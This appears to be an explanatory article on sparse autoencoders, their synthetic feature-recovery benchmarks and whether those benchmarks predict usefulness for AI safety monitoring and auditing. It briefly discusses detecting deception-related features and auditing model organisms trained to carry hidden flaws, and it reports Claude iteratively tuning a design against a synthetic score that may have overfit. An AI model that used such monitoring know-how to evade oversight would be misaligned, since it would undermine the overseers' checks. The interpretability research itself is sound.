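# Do synthetic benchmarks for sparse autoencoders predict usefulness in AI safety work?

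## What feature recovery is and why it was expected to help safety work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks down each snapshot of a larger network's internal activity into a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as French text, a bug in code or a lie. Nobody has a full list of what a real language model represents, so researchers can't check an SAE's output against the truth. Synthetic benchmarks avoid this problem by using known features. An experimenter makes up a set of features, mixes them into artificial activity, trains an SAE on the mixture and measures how well the SAE recovers them.

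People who work on AI safety want sparse autoencoders to help with practical tasks, such as noticing when someone is using a model to plan an attack or finding a model's hidden flaw before release. A good score on synthetic data shows that a sparse autoencoder will help with these tasks only if several assumptions hold.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. You can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A small research model might use 256 numbers per activation.

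A feature is a property that the model represents in its activations, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that each feature has its own direction in this space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength:

$$a \approx \sum_j s_j w_j$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $s_j$ is its strength on this input. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stresses that only the last step, combining the feature directions into the activation, is linear. Working out from the text whether a feature is present can be arbitrarily complicated. The hypothesis has a weak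 form (some concepts are directions) and a strong form (all of them are). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes reported counterexamples to the strong form in some models.

A space of 256 dimensions has room for at most 256 directions at right angles to one another. A model that represents more features than that has to let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. Researchers proposed it to explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. Overlap causes interference, so a reading of one feature also picks up a bit of the features it overlaps with. Interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, and many features of language surely are. Elhage and colleagues give themselves as an example, since language models have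 learned about some of them even though their names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case fits on a sheet of paper. Draw three arrows of length 1 from a common point, 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (0,\,1), \quad w_2 = \left(\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2},\,-\tfrac12\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2},\,-\tfrac12\right)$$

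To read a feature, take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The dot product of any arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. So if only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two are pure interference. A threshold at zero, which turns every negative number into zero and which machine-learning researchers call a ReLU, removes them and leaves the right answer. With more features active the result is less tidy:

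| Strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Raw readings | Readings after the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, −0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two equally strong features, the threshold picks out the right pair but halves their strengths. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through the case of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, in which two of the three active features vanish. When all three are equally strong, the arrows cancel out. The activation is then the same as if no feature were active, so no readout can tell the two cases apart.

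How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about one in a hundred of the inputs with any active feature has more than one. If each is active on 30% of inputs, about a third do. Cui and colleagues prove a related general result, that the simplified SAEs they analyse are guaranteed to fully recover the true features only when those features are extremely sparse.

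Small networks learn the triangle arrangement in training. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of synthetic features into a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. When the features were active most of the time, a network with n dimensions kept only the n most important ones. As the features became active less often, the network fitted in more of them, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions, then as triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. The team expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but they were much less sure that the regular shapes would.

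### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

In the triangle the directions are given. For a real model an investigator has only the activations, and has to estimate both the directions and their number. An SAE does this with two layers. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, one for each latent (a unit of the SAE):

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i \cdot a + b_i)$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the latents that came out above zero:

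$$\hat{a} = c + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction of length 1, and serves as the SAE's guess at a feature direction. The vectors $u_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ and $c$ are learned too. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method, with a slightly different way of controlling the length of the directions, to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token.

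The penalty also makes latents weaker than they should be. If the right strength for a latent is 2 and $\lambda$ is 1, the loss is smallest at 1.5, because reducing the strength from 2 to 1.5 lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error. Later designs reduce this shrinkage. One of them, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input.

A deeper problem is that the true features appear nowhere in the loss, so an SAE can do well on both terms and still learn the wrong things. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" are features at right angles, and every text about a retriever is also a text about a dog. The faithful solution uses two latents on a retriever text, each at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. Another solution has one latent that fires only for dogs that are not retrievers, and a second whose direction blends "dog" with "retriever".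 It rebuilds every activation just as exactly, but its penalty on a retriever text is about 1.41. Training therefore favours the second solution, in which the apparent "dog" latent does not fire on retrievers. Anyone using that latent to detect dogs would miss them. Researchers call this absorption, and Shi and colleagues review a case of it.

An SAE recovers a feature if one of its latents has a learned direction that points the same way as the feature's true direction, and if that latent fires on the inputs where the feature is present. An SAE can meet one condition without the other.

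### The first tests with planted features

A team at the company Conjecture ran an early test of this in late 2022. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and built artificial activations in which about five features were active at a time, some more often than others. Then they trained a plain SAE on these activations. For each planted direction, they found the closest learned one and took the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. They had not been sure this would work, because an SAE might have found other directions that reconstructed the activations equally well. With $\lambda$ in the right range, the SAE recovered nearly all the planted directions, even when it had several times more latents than there were features. When $\lambda$ was too low, it reconstructed the activations well but recovered the planted directions poorly.

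The same team also trained SAEs on a language model with 31 million parameters. They had no true directions to compare with, so they used indirect signs that had tracked recovery on the toy data, such as the number of latents that never fired. The curves differed enough from the toy ones that the team could not say whether they had found the model's features. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* (2023) describes a further attempt on a much smaller language model, where the curves were closer to the toy ones. This is weak support for the method, since similar curves don't show that the SAE found the model's features. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied SAEs to language models proper, motivated by superposition. Researchers also kept using synthetic tests, mostly small ones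 built for a single paper.

### Why a list of features would help with safety

Elhage and colleagues hoped for a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people, and they thought a complete list of its features would help greatly. An investigator with the full list can make statements about everything the model represents, including problems that nobody thought to look for, which the team called "unknown unknowns". Because a model that represents the world will also represent unpleasant behaviour, they did not expect to show that a model has no feature for deception. They hoped to show something closer to such features playing no part in particular computations.

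Templeton and colleagues later reported latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to deception, power-seeking, flattery and dangerous content. They warned against reading much into the mere existence of these latents. A model can represent the concept of lying, or be capable of lying, without lying to anyone. A latent that fires on a novel about a con man is evidence that the model represents the concept, but little evidence that it lies.

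Two kinds of safety work could use features, and they have different requirements for an SAE. One is monitoring, which means checking a model's inputs, outputs or activations during use for a known kind of problem, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Because the problem is known in advance, people can collect and label examples with and without it. They can then use those examples to train a linear probe, which is a simpler tool than an SAE. A probe is one weight vector $v$ and one offset $t$, fitted so that, for an activation vector $a$, $v \cdot a + t$ is positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent. Training and running a probe takes very little compute. However, a probe covers only the property in its labels, may rely on quirks of the examples, and can succeed by using information that the model itself never uses.

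Auditing means investigating a model for problems that nobody may have named in advance. If nobody has named the problem, there are no labeled examples for training a probe. An SAE needs no labels, and it produces a long list of candidate features for the investigator to read. Elhage and colleagues' hope about unknown unknowns applies most directly to this use. The alternatives to an SAE are also different in auditing, since an auditor can question the model, read its outputs or search its training data. A method could easily be useful for auditing but useless for monitoring, and a single score for feature recovery does not distinguish between the two uses.

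### From a synthetic score to a useful tool

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is the most ambitious synthetic test so far, with 16,384 planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it as a "controlled lower-bound test". Its data is built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis, on which SAEs rest, and they argue that a design that fails on such data has little hope on a real language model. That inference is fairly safe, provided that the artificial data is not harder than real data in some other respect. They also claim that performance on the benchmark transfers to SAEs trained on real models, but this claim is about which designs do better than others, and a better design may still fail to catch a harmful request. Inferring from a good synthetic score that an SAE will be useful for safety requires at least four assumptions.

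One assumption is that real activations resemble what the generator produces. The generator adds up straight directions, only a few of which are active at a time, and it fixes how many features there are, how often each fires and which ones fire together. The early toy data had two features per dimension, while the Conjecture team very tentatively estimated more than 400 per dimension for their small language model. The assumption would be wrong if much of a real activation consisted of something the generator leaves out. Curved features might be an example. Shi and colleagues discuss work that found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles, which take up two dimensions instead of a single direction. This is unsettled, because a circle can also arise when a model compresses a dozen correlated one-dimensional features. Features that are active most of the time would also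 be a problem, because recovery depends heavily on sparsity.

Next, a method that recovers features from the generator must also recover them from real models. Resemblance between the two does not guarantee this, since a small difference might prevent recovery and a large one might not. The assumption is also hard to test because the true features of a real model are unknown, so the evidence has to come from stand-ins. Some researchers use networks trained on chess or Othello moves, where the state of the board gives a partial list of what the network should represent. Others use proxy metrics, which are scores meant to track feature quality on ordinary language models. The case for the assumption would be weaker if the designs that did best on synthetic data did worse than others on these stand-ins, or if the proxy metrics did not track recovery even where the true features are known.

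The link to safety then requires that the concept of interest correspond to a few features. "Harmful intent" is a human category, and a model may represent it as one direction, as a loose collection of hundreds (weapons, anger, evasive wording, certain chemicals), or not at all. A k-sparse probe, which is a linear classifier that may use only $k$ of an SAE's latents, can test this. If it needs a very large $k$ to perform nearly as well as an ordinary linear probe on the same activations, then either the concept is spread across many features or the SAE has missed the feature that represents it. The distinction matters for theory, but for someone who wants a detector today, either explanation means that a few of the SAE's latents won't work as well as the ordinary probe.

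Even if all of that holds, reading the concept from an SAE's latents has to work better than methods that need less computation. According to Shi and colleagues, training Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, while a probe needs only one small fit per concept. Reusing an SAE for many concepts can offset some of this difference. In monitoring, the SAE fails this test if a linear probe trained on the same labels detects the concept at least as well, especially on kinds of text that neither tool saw in training. The negative results of 2025 on harmful intent mostly concern this comparison. In auditing, the natural test uses a model organism, which is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. The SAE fails to justify the extra computation if auditors without it find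 the flaw as often and as quickly as auditors who have it.

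## SynthSAEBench: feature recovery with 16,384 known features

SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, consists of software for making artificial activations and one standard configuration, with 16,384 features, on which anyone can train an SAE. It is meant to help with two problems in comparing SAE designs. Synthetic tests built for a single paper make it hard to compare designs across papers, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that typical ones plant fewer than ten features, which fire independently of one another. Scores from tests on real language models vary so much between training runs that small differences between designs can't be detected.

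### How the generator makes one activation

Before making any data, the generator chooses a direction for each feature, which stays the same for every activation. It draws 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space and pushes them slightly apart with a short optimisation. There are about 21 features per dimension, so their directions have to overlap. The cosine between a feature's direction and its closest neighbour's is about 0.15 on average.

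To make an activation, the generator first decides which features fire. Each feature $j$ has a base probability $p_j$ of firing, from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest. Most features are rare, as most words are in a language. The generator draws a number $g_j$ for each feature from a standard normal distribution, and the feature fires if

$$g_j > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_j)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The threshold is 0.25 for a feature that should fire 40% of the time, and 3.29 for one that should fire once in 2,000 activations. The numbers $g_j$ are correlated, because each of them is a weighted sum of 25 random numbers that all features share and one that belongs to the feature alone. Features with similar weights tend to fire together. In the standard configuration the weights are small, and the correlation between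 two of these numbers is typically only about 0.05 in either direction.

Each firing feature gets a strength $s_j$ from another normal distribution, whose mean ranges from 5 for the most common features to 4 for the rarest. Negative strengths become zero.

The generator then applies a hierarchy. Nearly 10,900 of the features belong to 128 trees, each with three levels below its root and up to four children per feature. If a parent feature such as "dog" is inactive, the generator sets its children, such as "poodle" and "golden retriever", to zero. If "dog" is active and several of its children would fire, the generator keeps one at random, since a single animal can't be both. It also makes a child's activation stronger when its parent's is stronger.

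These rules would make child features rarer than planned, so the generator compensates by proposing them more often. Suppose a parent fires on 10% of inputs and each of its four children should fire on 2%. A child can fire only when its parent does, so it must fire on 20% of the inputs where its parent fires. Some of its firings will be removed because a sibling is chosen instead, so the generator raises the rate to 32%. After the random choice among siblings, each child fires on about 1.97% of all inputs, close to the planned 2%.

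Finally, the generator multiplies each feature direction by its strength, sums the results, and adds a constant offset. On average, 34 of the 16,384 strengths are above zero. The resulting activations have about the same magnitude as those in one layer of Pythia-160m, a small open language model that also uses 768 numbers per activation.

A rough calculation shows how interference can make rare features hard to detect reliably. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04, so with 34 features active at strengths of 4 to 5, the interference on any one reading is about 1. A feature that is present adds 4 or 5 to its own reading, so it is usually easy to tell from one that is absent. But most features are rare, and for a rare feature even a low false alarm rate can produce more false detections than true ones.

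### Scoring an SAE against the planted features

One score, explained variance, needs no knowledge of the true features and is also available for real models:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|a - \hat{a}\|^2}{\text{total variance of } a}$$

A perfect reconstruction gives 1. The other scores compare the SAE with what the generator did.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the learned directions are right. It takes the cosine between every learned direction $d_i$ and every true direction $w_j$, ignoring the sign. An algorithm then pairs each latent with a different feature so that the cosines of the pairs add up to as much as possible. For an SAE with 4,096 latents,

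$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j)} |d_i \cdot w_j|$$

With 16,384 features to choose from, even a random direction has a cosine similarity of around 0.15 with the nearest one, so the lowest realistic score is above zero.

Uniqueness measures whether latents duplicate each other. Each latent is matched to its closest feature, and the score is the number of different features matched divided by the number of latents. The score is 1 if every latent matches a different feature.

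F1 measures whether the latents fire at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction is closest. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, recall $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a feature is present in 100 of 10,000 activations, and its latent fires on 90 of those and on 60 others. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.72. The benchmark reports the average over all latents.

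F1 is an average over latents, so features that no latent has learned don't lower it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect SAEs for real models will always be too narrow too. This leaves at least 12,288 features without a latent of their own. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which uses SynthSAEBench to check other scores, assumes that SAEs of this width learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. About 25 of the 34 features active on an average input belong to that group, so the other nine would have no latent.

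This omission could matter a lot for safety work, since a dangerous concept may be rare. Even the rarest features in the benchmark are fairly common by the standards of language. At a rate of one in 2,000, a feature appears about 100,000 times in the benchmark's 200 million training activations. The example that Elhage and colleagues gave, their own names, would appear fewer than 200 times in 200 million tokens.

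### The five designs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on 200 million activations each, with L0, the average number of latents active per input, ranging from 15 to 45. They repeated each run with five random seeds. One SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on a single high-end GPU.

The standard design uses the penalty on latent strengths described earlier. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and sets any value below it to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, which fixes the average number of active latents per input but lets the number for each input vary.

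A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has to reconstruct the activation several times over, with more latents each time. In the version they tested, the loss is

$$\|a - \hat{a}_{128}\|^2 + \|a - \hat{a}_{512}\|^2 + \|a - \hat{a}_{2048}\|^2 + \|a - \hat{a}_{4096}\|^2$$

where $\hat{a}_{128}$ is the reconstruction from the first 128 latents alone, and so on. (During training there is also a term that revives latents which have stopped firing.) This works against absorption, as in the earlier example of the "dog" latent that does not fire on retrievers. The first 128 latents have room for "dog" but probably not for each breed. If the "dog" latent stayed silent on retrievers, the reconstruction from those 128 latents would be poor on every retriever text, so training pushes it to fire on all dogs.

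A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It picks its latents one at a time. Starting with the whole activation as the remainder $r_0 = a$, it finds the latent $i$ whose direction has the largest dot product with the remainder, and subtracts that part:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_i \cdot r_t)\, d_i$$

It repeats this a fixed number of times. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so this procedure can express more than a single linear reading followed by a threshold.

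### Results

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso publish exact scores for two L0 values, 20 and 25. An SAE that perfectly tracked the 4,096 most frequent features would have an L0 of about 25.

| Design | F1, L0 = 20 | F1, L0 = 25 | MCC, L0 = 25 | Uniqueness, L0 = 25 | Explained variance, L0 = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.999 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.984 | 0.792 |
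| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.989 | 0.795 |
| Standard | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.898 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.828 | 0.835 |

Matching Pursuit gives the best reconstruction, but its latents are the least reliable detectors. Someone who chose among these designs by explained variance, as one might on a real model, would therefore pick it. Explained variance also differs little between designs, from 0.77 to 0.84, while F1 ranges from 0.45 to 0.88.

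To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same, so that features overlapped more when there were fewer dimensions. As the overlap grew, the other designs reconstructed worse, as expected, while Matching Pursuit reconstructed better but its MCC and F1 fell. Matching Pursuit chooses latents step by step, which probably lets it use accidental overlaps between features to cancel the remaining error, whether or not the latents it picks correspond to anything in the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this is why simple encoders have been hard to beat in practice. The experiment requires known features and control over their overlap, so nobody could have run it on a language model.

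L0, the average number of latents that fire on an input, matters almost as much as the SAE's design. As L0 rises, recall rises and precision falls, because some of the additional latents fire when their feature is absent. BatchTopK's F1 drops from 0.82 to 0.73 between L0 levels of 20 and 25, even though 25 is the true number of active features per input among the most frequent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to absorption. An SAE that represents "dog" and "golden retriever" with one latent instead of two needs fewer latents than there are active features. If it has to use 25 anyway, the extra ones probably fire when their features are absent.

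Matryoshka's lead therefore depends on L0. It is 0.15 in F1 at an L0 of 25 but only about 0.04 at 20, where BatchTopK is slightly ahead on MCC (0.753 against 0.746). Matryoshka SAEs have many latents that almost never fire at low L0, which seems to explain their weaker results there. If each design is used at the better of the two L0 values, Matryoshka is still ahead by 0.055. Choosing the better L0 is harder on a language model because the true number of active features is unknown.

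### Comparison with supervised probes

Linear probes detect the benchmark's features more accurately than the best SAE does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using 2 million activations labelled with the features that had fired. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the best SAE. SAEs also tend to do worse than probes on real models, and the benchmark reproduces this gap with data in which every feature is a direction.

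The comparison is uneven, however. Each probe was trained with the correct label for every example, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tuned its threshold on labelled data to maximise F1. The SAEs had to learn both directions and thresholds without labels. The averages also cover slightly different sets of features, since the probes' average is over a fixed list and the SAE's is over whichever features its latents matched most closely. The probes' scores show that the activations contain enough information for a nearly perfect linear detector, but not that an unsupervised method could find it.

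The comparison is still the relevant one for monitoring, where labels are usually available. An auditor without labels might find an F1 of 0.88 quite useful if the right latents were on the list.

### The lower-bound argument

No SAE design perfectly recovers the features in SynthSAEBench, even though they are all straight directions. Defenders of SAEs often explain poor results on language models by saying that real features may not be straight directions, but that cannot be the reason here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, and that designers should improve SAEs on data like this before trying them on language models.

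However, the standard configuration is harder than real activations in at least one way, because its features overlap more than they might in a large model. Overlap shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions grows and depends only weakly on the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a modern language model with 6,000 or more dimensions could hold ten trillion features with an average closest overlap below 0.1, compared with 0.15 in the benchmark. They consider 0.15 reasonable because a billion features would produce roughly that much overlap in a small model with about 2,000 dimensions. A sparse autoencoder design that fails on the benchmark only because of heavy overlap might do better on a large model.

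Some of the shortfall also comes from the recommended width. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a post about later work on the benchmark, Chanin describes giving an SAE with 4,096 latents the true feature strengths and training only its decoder. It reached an MCC of about 0.87, so the best design's 0.79 is much closer to what is achievable at this width than it looks.

An SAE latent can fire on exactly the right texts and still point in a slightly wrong direction. Suppose the SAE has a latent for "dog" but none for four particular breeds, and each breed is present in 15% of dog texts, at the same strength as "dog". The best single direction for reconstructing dog texts is then "dog" plus 0.15 of each breed. If the five true feature directions are at right angles to each other, this learned direction has a cosine of about 0.96 with the true "dog" direction.

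Imperfect recovery on straight features also doesn't show that real features are straight, since a real SAE could suffer from both a poor training method and curved features. Passing the benchmark is probably necessary for an SAE design to work on a language model, but the model may contain further difficulties that the generator does not produce.

### Reproducing known patterns

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that the benchmark reproduces behavior researchers had already reported in real models. On SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs trained on language models, Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct real activations well but score poorly on those tests. SAE latents make worse detectors than supervised probes, and raising L0 increases recall but lowers precision. All of these results also occur on SynthSAEBench.

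The agreement makes the generator more believable, but less than a successful prediction would. These results were public before the benchmark existed, and the benchmark was built to include difficulties that earlier work had identified, such as hierarchy and correlation. About two thirds of the features belong to a hierarchy, and Matryoshka SAEs are good at hierarchies, so their success here is not very surprising. Many other generators might reproduce the same patterns but rank untried designs differently.

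The ranking usually stayed broadly the same when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength of the correlations, scaled down all the firing rates or built deeper family trees. But when they let the strength of each feature vary much more from one firing to the next, F1 dropped for every design, and the standard SAE, normally the worst or nearly the worst, had the best MCC. They don't know why. They also don't know how much feature strengths vary in a language model, so it is unclear which ranking applies there.

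A better test would be to improve a design on synthetic data and then check whether it also improves on real activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that TopK SAEs recovered features well in a synthetic setting but did not keep this advantage on Google's Gemma 2. The paper attributes the difference to the simplified synthetic data.

Chanin's later experiment is closer to a direct test. He had Claude, Anthropic's language model, try to raise the SynthSAEBench scores. In each round, Claude proposed a change to the SAE, ran the experiment and wrote a report, while Chanin occasionally added or removed ideas. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching the supervised probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Another researcher who had tried the same thing replied that his agents reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which switches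 off any active latent that contributes too little to the reconstruction.

One of Claude's changes came from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning. The SAE estimates each latent's strength, then uses the remaining error to correct the estimate. A little correction helped, but with more than three rounds, explained variance rose while the latents tracked the true features less well, much as happened with Matching Pursuit.

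These SAEs still trained without labels, but Claude chose among designs using a score that requires the true features, which nobody knows for a language model. So far Chanin has found no clear improvement from the chosen design on language models. The correction step seemed to break there at the setting that had worked best on the benchmark, and at weaker settings he could not separate its effect from noise. Testing a single change properly can cost more than $1,000. Chanin suspects that Claude had fitted the design too closely to one synthetic model, and he planned to build a set of models with different properties. Some of the changes may well help on real models, since noise could have hidden their effects. But the increase in F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 has not yet led to a demonstrated gain on a language model or in safety work.

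### What the generator leaves out

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge the limits of their data. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go, so the settings for these are guesses. Real networks may also have properties that nobody has thought to include. The generator draws every activation independently, whereas the tokens in a text depend on one another. Each planted feature has its own exact label, so the benchmark has no concepts spread over many features, as harmful intent might be.

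Of these omissions, researchers have studied curvature most closely. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic test with planted manifolds (smooth shapes such as curves and surfaces) instead of single directions.

The simplest case is a circle. Suppose a model represents the time of year as an angle $\theta$, at the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ in some plane. One number describes the concept, but its representation takes up two dimensions. An SAE could represent the circle compactly with latents that span the plane. It would need three, because latent strengths can't be negative. With the three arrows from the earlier example, spaced 120 degrees apart, any date would activate at most two latents.

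The SAE could also use twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart, roughly one for each month, and activate only the nearest. On average, this reproduces about 98% of the activation's squared length. It is slightly less accurate than the compact solution but uses one latent at a time instead of two, so an SAE trained to be sparse may well learn this solution instead. An investigator would then find twelve separate month detectors and might miss that they form a single concept.

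SynthSAEBench's scores aren't suited to circular features. MCC requires a true direction for each feature, but a circle has no preferred pair of axes. If the experimenter picked two axes and the SAE learned two rotated by 45 degrees, the cosines would be 0.71 even though both pairs describe the plane equally well.

Bhalla and colleagues used eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, with six variants of each. They placed the 48 shapes at random orientations in 128 dimensions and made each activation by summing one point from each of four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on 2 million of these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents per input. For their main score, they took as many latents as a shape has dimensions (two for a circle, three for a sphere) and measured how well those latents alone reconstruct the shape's contribution.

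This worked best when the SAE could use about four latents at a time. With fewer, the SAE split the shapes among unrelated groups of latents. When it could use more, it spread each shape over many redundant latents, so no small group was enough to reconstruct it. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. Crowding is unlikely to be the main cause, because the 48 shapes together take up roughly as many dimensions as the space has. SynthSAEBench is far more crowded, so the two tests challenge SAEs in quite different ways.

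They also found dilution in a real model, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. They looked at its activations for concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour, age and the year. They trained SAEs of five designs and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. The SAEs needed many more latents to reconstruct a concept than the concept has dimensions. Some latents for the year fired for years with a particular last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

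When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation gradually along one of these curves, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. This suggests that the curves affect the model's output and aren't just a by-product of how the researchers plotted the data. But the researchers had picked concepts that were likely to be continuous, so their results don't show what share of a model's concepts is curved.

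So an SAE can preserve nearly all the information about a curved concept even when none of its latents detects the concept well. Bhalla and colleagues partly fixed this by grouping latents by which ones fire together and which tend not to. This recovered known concepts in Llama, including temperature and political bias, and revealed one they had not looked for, the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider the grouping an unreliable workaround because many latents respond to several things at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add manifolds to their generator, though they expect scoring SAEs on them to be difficult.

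## Sparse autoencoders compared with random directions

A latent in a language model's SAE may seem to have a clear meaning because training found one of the model's features, or because of chance. An SAE has tens of thousands of latents, and some of them might match a recognisable pattern in text even if their directions were random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and five colleagues tested how much chance contributes by comparing ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had some parts kept random. The paper also includes a synthetic test, in which most SAE designs recovered far fewer features than they do on SynthSAEBench.

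### Good reconstruction, few features

For the synthetic test, Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and matched its other settings to the data, so a shortage of latents can't explain the results. They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. In one version of the data, every feature fired equally often, on about one input in 160. In the other, firing rates had a long tail, with a few common features and many rare ones.

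On the long-tailed data, three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, fewer than 300 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, compared with 99.9% when all features fired equally often. Both versions of the data had the same number of features and dimensions, so the long tail alone caused the difference.

Training favors common features because a missing feature causes an error only on inputs where it fires. Suppose the firing rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in 16 to one in 320,000, which gives about 20 active features per input. The most common 9% of features then account for about 59% of all firings, and the rarest half for less than 1%. If all features have similar strengths, an SAE could miss the rarest half and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance. It can also use its spare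 latents for blends of features, which improve the reconstruction without matching any single feature.

An SAE also has few examples of rare features to learn from. In this illustration, a million activations would contain only about three examples of the rarest feature, each mixed with some 20 other features. High explained variance is therefore almost no evidence that an SAE has a latent for any particular rare concept.

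Korznikov and colleagues then ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, scoring each design by the average cosine similarity between each feature and its closest match. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. On the same artificial data, Matryoshka had come first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own comparison, which did not include TopK. The two teams used different training settings and scores, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the change in Matryoshka's rank is still worrying.

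### How hard the synthetic task is

One might object that 3,200 features in 100 dimensions is simply too crowded. The theory of compressed sensing, which deals with recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a rough way to check. If $k$ of $N$ features are active and their directions are random and known, the number of dimensions needed to work out their strengths is about

$$2k \ln\frac{N}{k}$$

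Candès and Recht (2011), in *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models*, cite a slightly larger figure, with an extra $1.25k$, as the best known bound for a standard method. That method looks for the set of strengths with the smallest total among those that reproduce the activation exactly.

| | Korznikov and colleagues' test | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features, $N$ | 3,200 | 16,384 |
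| Active at a time, $k$ | 20 | 34 |
| Dimensions needed, roughly | 200 | 420 |
| Dimensions available | 100 | 768 |

By this estimate, the test has about half the dimensions it needs, while SynthSAEBench has nearly twice as many as it needs. This probably explains part of the difference in results.

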